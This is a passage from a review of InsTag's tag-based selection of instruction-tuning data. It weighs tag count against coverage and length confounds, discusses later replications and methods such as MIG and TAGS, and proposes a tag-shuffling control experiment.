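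In the first experiment, they varied the average number of tags while aiming to keep coverage at 100%. They drew ten sets in turn from the sorted pool, each from the top of what remained, with averages from 16.6 down to 6.7. All ten beat the random baseline, and scores generally rose with the number of tags, although sets with similar averages didn't follow a clear order.

In the second experiment, they kept the average at about 5 tags and varied coverage from roughly 20% to 100%. Scores rose only from about 5.6 to 5.85, and changing coverage between 50% and 90% made little difference.

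These results suggest that coverage contributed little to the 0.68 advantage. Random samples already covered 71.9% of the tags and scored 5.76. Raising coverage to 100% with about 5 tags per sample gives roughly 5.85, and the remaining gain, to 6.44, came with the increase from 5 to 16.6 tags per sample. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for choosing samples with many tags than for covering a wide range of tags.

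This is a little surprising, because InsTag's open vocabulary was built to measure coverage. One possible reason is that MT-Bench has only eight categories of question, so a model would lose no marks for never having seen a request for braille transcription.

### Long conversations

Lu and colleagues counted tags per conversation in these experiments, so a conversation of four simple turns, each with four different tags, has 16 tags, about the average for the chosen samples. The method therefore probably picked many long conversations, whether or not any single instruction in them was complicated.

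A long conversation also gives the model more text to learn from. If the amount of text rose in proportion to the number of tags, the 6,000 chosen samples would have contained as much text as 22,000 average ones (6,000 × 16.56 / 4.48). Random selection reached 6.27 with only 10,000 samples, so extra text could account for up to 0.5 of the 0.68 advantage. The true share is hard to guess because Lu and colleagues don't report the length of the chosen samples or a comparison with random samples of equal length.

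Length has also worked surprisingly well as a selection rule. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on the 1,000 Alpaca samples with the longest responses. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained on LIMA's hand-curated samples in 46.3% of comparisons, and preferred the LIMA model's in 28.3%. The model also beat one trained on all 52,000 Alpaca samples, and people told to ignore length preferred its answers in 71% of 425 judgments.

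The LIMA model lost to a model whose answers were about as long as its own, so LLM judges' tendency to favour long answers can't fully explain the loss. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long responses are harder to memorize and contain more useful information.

*Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports a similar result across several datasets. Selecting long responses beat random selection in every comparison, and also beat selecting for quality and for diversity. With 3,000 samples, selecting for diversity did worse than random selection.

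All of these rules use the length of the response, whereas InsTag's tags describe only the instructions. The most relevant comparison is from Liu and colleagues, who tested tag count and both kinds of length in the same experiment. They selected 6,000 samples from two pools, using one property at a time. The stronger pool was close to InsTag's, and the weaker one combined Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant and FLAN. The table gives MT-Bench scores.

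| Samples chosen by | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest instructions | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Most tags | 6.18 | 4.98 |
| Highest Evol Complexity score | 6.27 | 5.57 |

Evol Complexity is their own measure. To build it, they had ChatGPT rewrite each of 2,000 Alpaca instructions five times, making it harder each time, and then rank all six versions together. They trained a small model to predict the resulting scores for new instructions.

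On the stronger pool, choosing by tags clearly beat choosing by either kind of length. Tag count therefore measures more than the number of words in an instruction. For example, a simple request with a long pasted document would get few tags.

But none of the rules chose samples by their number of turns, and the weaker pool gives some reason to suspect that this number affects model quality. In that pool, choosing the samples with the most tags beat random choice by only 0.05. One possible explanation is that its datasets, Alpaca, Dolly and FLAN, consist mostly of single exchanges, so selecting by tag count can't bring in many long conversations. Another is that the pool may contain many poor responses, which tags on the instruction don't help remove.

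*A Preliminary Study of the Intrinsic Relationship between Complexity and Alignment* (2023) offers some evidence that the benefit of more complicated instructions doesn't come only from their extra text. The study added ten elements to each of 1,000 Alpaca instructions, which raised the average sample from 186 to 607 tokens (words or pieces of words). As a control, it trained another model on 4,000 ordinary Alpaca samples, which had 24% more text in total. The model trained on the complicated instructions still had a 16.8% higher win rate.

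This rules out the total amount of text as the explanation, but not the length of each sample. The complicated samples were over three times as long as the ordinary ones, and the experiments with long responses suggest that length alone can help. A better control for InsTag would pair each chosen conversation with a random one with the same number of turns and about as much text.

### Later tests of InsTag's selection

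Liu and colleagues also ran InsTag's full method, using the public InsTagger model in place of ChatGPT. A model trained on the 6,000 samples it selected scored 6.09 on MT-Bench, 0.25 above random selection instead of 0.68. On AlpacaEval it scored 72.8%, slightly below the 73.9% for random selection.

InsTagger's mistakes, changes in training, and chance may each explain some of the difference from the original 6.44. The full method also did no better than its parts. Choosing data by tag count alone scored 6.18, and choosing only for new tags scored 6.10.

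Two papers have since tested InsTag's selection on newer models and much larger pools. *MIG* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025, not the group behind TagRouter) used three base models and three pools. The paper that introduced TAGS, by Niu and colleagues, used three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's 2025 model family. Both papers computed one average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning and another over three benchmarks on which an LLM judge rates open-ended answers. The overall score, out of 100, is the mean of those two averages.

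The table shows how much better or worse InsTag's selection did than random selection. The first seven rows use 50,000 samples from either Tulu 3, which has 939,000, or OpenHermes 2.5, which has about a million. The last row uses 6,000 samples from InsTag's original pool.

| Base model and pool | Open-ended answers | Knowledge and reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 | −1.15 | −0.11 | −0.64 |
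| Mistral 7B, Tulu 3 | +1.61 | +1.13 | +1.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Tulu 3 | +0.51 | +1.81 | +1.16 |
| Qwen3 8B, Tulu 3 | +1.09 | −0.42 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3 4B, Tulu 3 | +0.63 | −0.23 | +0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenHermes 2.5 | +3.24 | −1.57 | +0.83 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Tulu 3 | +0.03 | +0.12 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, InsTag's pool | +1.95 | −3.50 | −0.77 |

Two of the averages in *MIG* don't match the individual scores beside them. The table corrects the one for Qwen2.5, because the overall score shows which figure is right. The other is InsTag's knowledge average on OpenHermes. If the individual scores there are correct, the overall gain in that row is 1.67 instead of 0.83.

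InsTag beat random selection overall in six of the eight comparisons, but the average gain was only about 0.3 points. A fair coin would also give six or more heads in eight tosses about 14% of the time.

The gains are small relative to other sources of variation. Chen and colleagues used only one random draw per pool. When they trained Llama 3.1 on their 50,000 random Tulu 3 samples for four passes instead of three, the overall score fell by 1.13 points, more than most of InsTag's gains. A single benchmark can also determine the result. On Qwen3 8B, InsTag's model scored 4.74 points higher on ARC, a set of science questions, which added 0.40 to its overall score. On the other eight benchmarks combined, it scored slightly lower than the model trained on random samples.

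In the two middle columns, InsTag's selection improved open-ended answers in seven of eight cases but lowered the knowledge average in five. On InsTag's own pool, the score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 42.69 to 28.66, but the school mathematics score rose from 32.07 to 36.62.

Chen and colleagues suspect that tag counts favour conversations with many turns, which help with chat, over mathematics and programming samples, which usually have one turn. This fits most of the results, except the gain in school mathematics. It also suggests that the judge-based benchmarks of 2023 were the most likely to favour models trained on InsTag's selection.

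Some researchers doubt that any selection method is worth using on large pools. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, reran several methods on OpenHermes 2.5 and WildChat and found that almost none reliably beat random selection by a significant margin. However, they tested only methods in which a model scores the data itself, without help from a stronger one. They classed InsTag with the methods that use a stronger model, which they left out because of the cost, so their result isn't direct evidence against tags.

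Their explanation may still apply to InsTag. A method can do well on a small pool from one source and lose its advantage on a large, mixed pool, because a random sample of a mixed pool is already varied. They also concluded that diversity matters more than quality in such pools, which gives some support to selecting by coverage. They found that filtering by length gave stable improvements, especially for weaker base models.

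Any claim that a small tagged subset equals a large dataset needs to be checked against a random subset of the same size. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a small study that used no tags, shows why. It selected 15,607 reasoning samples for their structure from a pool of 62,562, and predicted in advance that these would beat random samples by more than 2 percentage points. Training on the selected samples gave a score of 69.5, compared with 69.0 for the random samples and 69.5 for the whole pool. Without the random set, the selection method would have appeared to explain why a quarter of the data matched the full pool.

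### Tags combined with quality scores

More recent methods have gained more from tags by using them differently. MIG, the method that Chen and colleagues introduced, gives each sample a quality score from the models that Liu and colleagues built for their own selection method, DEITA. It then chooses samples one at a time to increase the total value of all tags, where

value of a tag = (sum of the quality scores of chosen samples with that tag)^0.8

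Because of the exponent, each additional sample with the same tag adds less. If every sample has a quality score of 1, the first sample with the tag *translation* adds 1, the second adds 0.74 and the hundredth adds 0.32. InsTag's rule is cruder, because a tag counts only the first time within one pass.

MIG also shares value between tags with similar meanings. A good sample tagged *loop* also adds a little value to *for loop*, so MIG is less likely to choose another sample just because the tagger used a different phrase.

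| Overall score | Random | InsTag | DEITA | MIG | TAGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.81 | 51.17 | 52.83 | 55.32 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 48.51 | 49.88 | 47.69 | 51.73 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.32 | 58.48 | 58.11 | 59.81 | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.16 | 60.50 | 59.79 | 61.46 | 63.93 |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.03 | 58.23 | 56.78 | 59.88 | 60.85 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.70 | 47.78 | 45.48 | 49.46 | 51.05 |

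All of these models were trained on 50,000 samples from Tulu 3. MIG beat random selection by 1.3 to 3.5 points and beat TAGS by 2.8 to 3.8 points.

The quality scores can't be the only reason, because DEITA uses the same kind of scores without tags and did worse than random selection on four of the six models. To avoid repetition, DEITA skips any sample whose embedding is too close to that of one already chosen. QDIT, an older method that combines embeddings with a quality score, is a closer comparison with MIG. Both groups tested QDIT, and Chen and colleagues gave it DEITA's scores. MIG beat QDIT on all six models and on the two other pools, by 0.4 to 3.9 points. This is probably the best evidence that tags help in selecting data, although the two methods also use different formulas to combine quality with diversity.

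Sharing value between tags seems to matter a great deal. When Chen and colleagues switched it off, MIG's score on Llama 3.1 dropped from 55.32 to 52.56, only 0.75 above random selection. The most likely reason is that the vocabulary still had many near-synonyms after normalization. They used InsTagger, which produced 9,471 tags that occurred at least twice, compared with 6,587 in InsTag's vocabulary.

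The 55.32 is somewhat inflated because it is the best result from at least 16 combinations of vocabulary size, similarity threshold and sharing strength that Chen and colleagues tried on this pool. Most nearby settings scored between 54 and 55. Niu and colleagues, who had no reason to favour MIG because it competes with their own method, found smaller gains of 1.3 to 1.9 points on Qwen3, though these were still larger than InsTag's.

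In TAGS, Niu and colleagues combined their more specific tags with DEITA's quality and complexity scores. On Qwen3 8B, even the version without the tag tree scored 2.06 points above MIG.

They attribute the larger gain to the finer tags. That is plausible, but the two methods also weight their scores differently, and the TAGS result is sensitive to the settings of its formula. A cleaner test would use MIG's formula unchanged with both sets of tags.

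Niu and colleagues also found that adding the complexity score slightly lowered the overall average, although it helped on harder reasoning tests. The score differs from tag count, but the result makes it less likely that complexity is what improves training.

TACOS also did better with its tags than without them, but it uses tags only to group similar samples, so this result supports using tags for grouping, but not using tag count. The equal-size comparison for Infinity Instruct Subject is less relevant here because it measured coverage with embeddings instead of tags.

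### What a better model proves about the tags

Researchers sometimes treat training results as evidence that tags measure diversity and complexity. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024), for example, used InsTag to check a method for making instructions harder. After an earlier method rewrote a set of programming instructions, the average number of tags per instruction in a sample of 100 rose from 4.06 to 4.55, and the trained model's HumanEval score rose from 57.9 to 64.0. The study concludes that more complex and diverse data markedly improves performance.

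The two increases may be largely unrelated. Rewriting an instruction changes its length, its difficulty and the response it gets. Any of these could improve the model, and the extra half a tag per instruction could be a side effect of the rewriting.

InsTag's selection results have a similar weakness. The sampling method checks only whether two tags are the same, not what they mean. If someone replaced each tag with a unique number, such as 4071 for *web development*, the method would choose the same samples and train the same model. A training gain therefore shows only that the tags are related to something that makes samples useful, not that they describe the instructions correctly.

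Tags can help select training data even when they are incomplete or coarse. MIG used tags from InsTagger, which missed over half of the reference tags in TaggerEval. Vocabulary size made only a moderate difference to MIG's score, which was 55.32 with 4,531 tags, 53.97 with 839 and 53.63 with 6,738. The score with 839 tags was still 2.16 points above random selection. A vocabulary that small would merge too many different intentions to be good for auditing a dataset, but it is enough to stop a selection method from taking too many similar samples.

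The tags may be accurate even if choosing data by them doesn't beat random selection. A tagger could correctly count the demands in each instruction, but training on the most demanding instructions might still not help if the responses paired with them were poor or the base model could already follow them.

Shuffling the tags would help separate these possibilities. Researchers could group samples by length, number of turns and number of tags, then exchange the tag lists at random within each group. This would preserve each sample's tag count and the overall vocabulary, but the tags would no longer describe the instructions. The researchers could then select 6,000 samples using the real tags and 6,000 using the shuffled ones, and train several models on each set. If both kinds of model did equally well, InsTag's advantage would come from tag count and properties correlated with it, such as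 length. If the real tags produced better models, their content would matter too.
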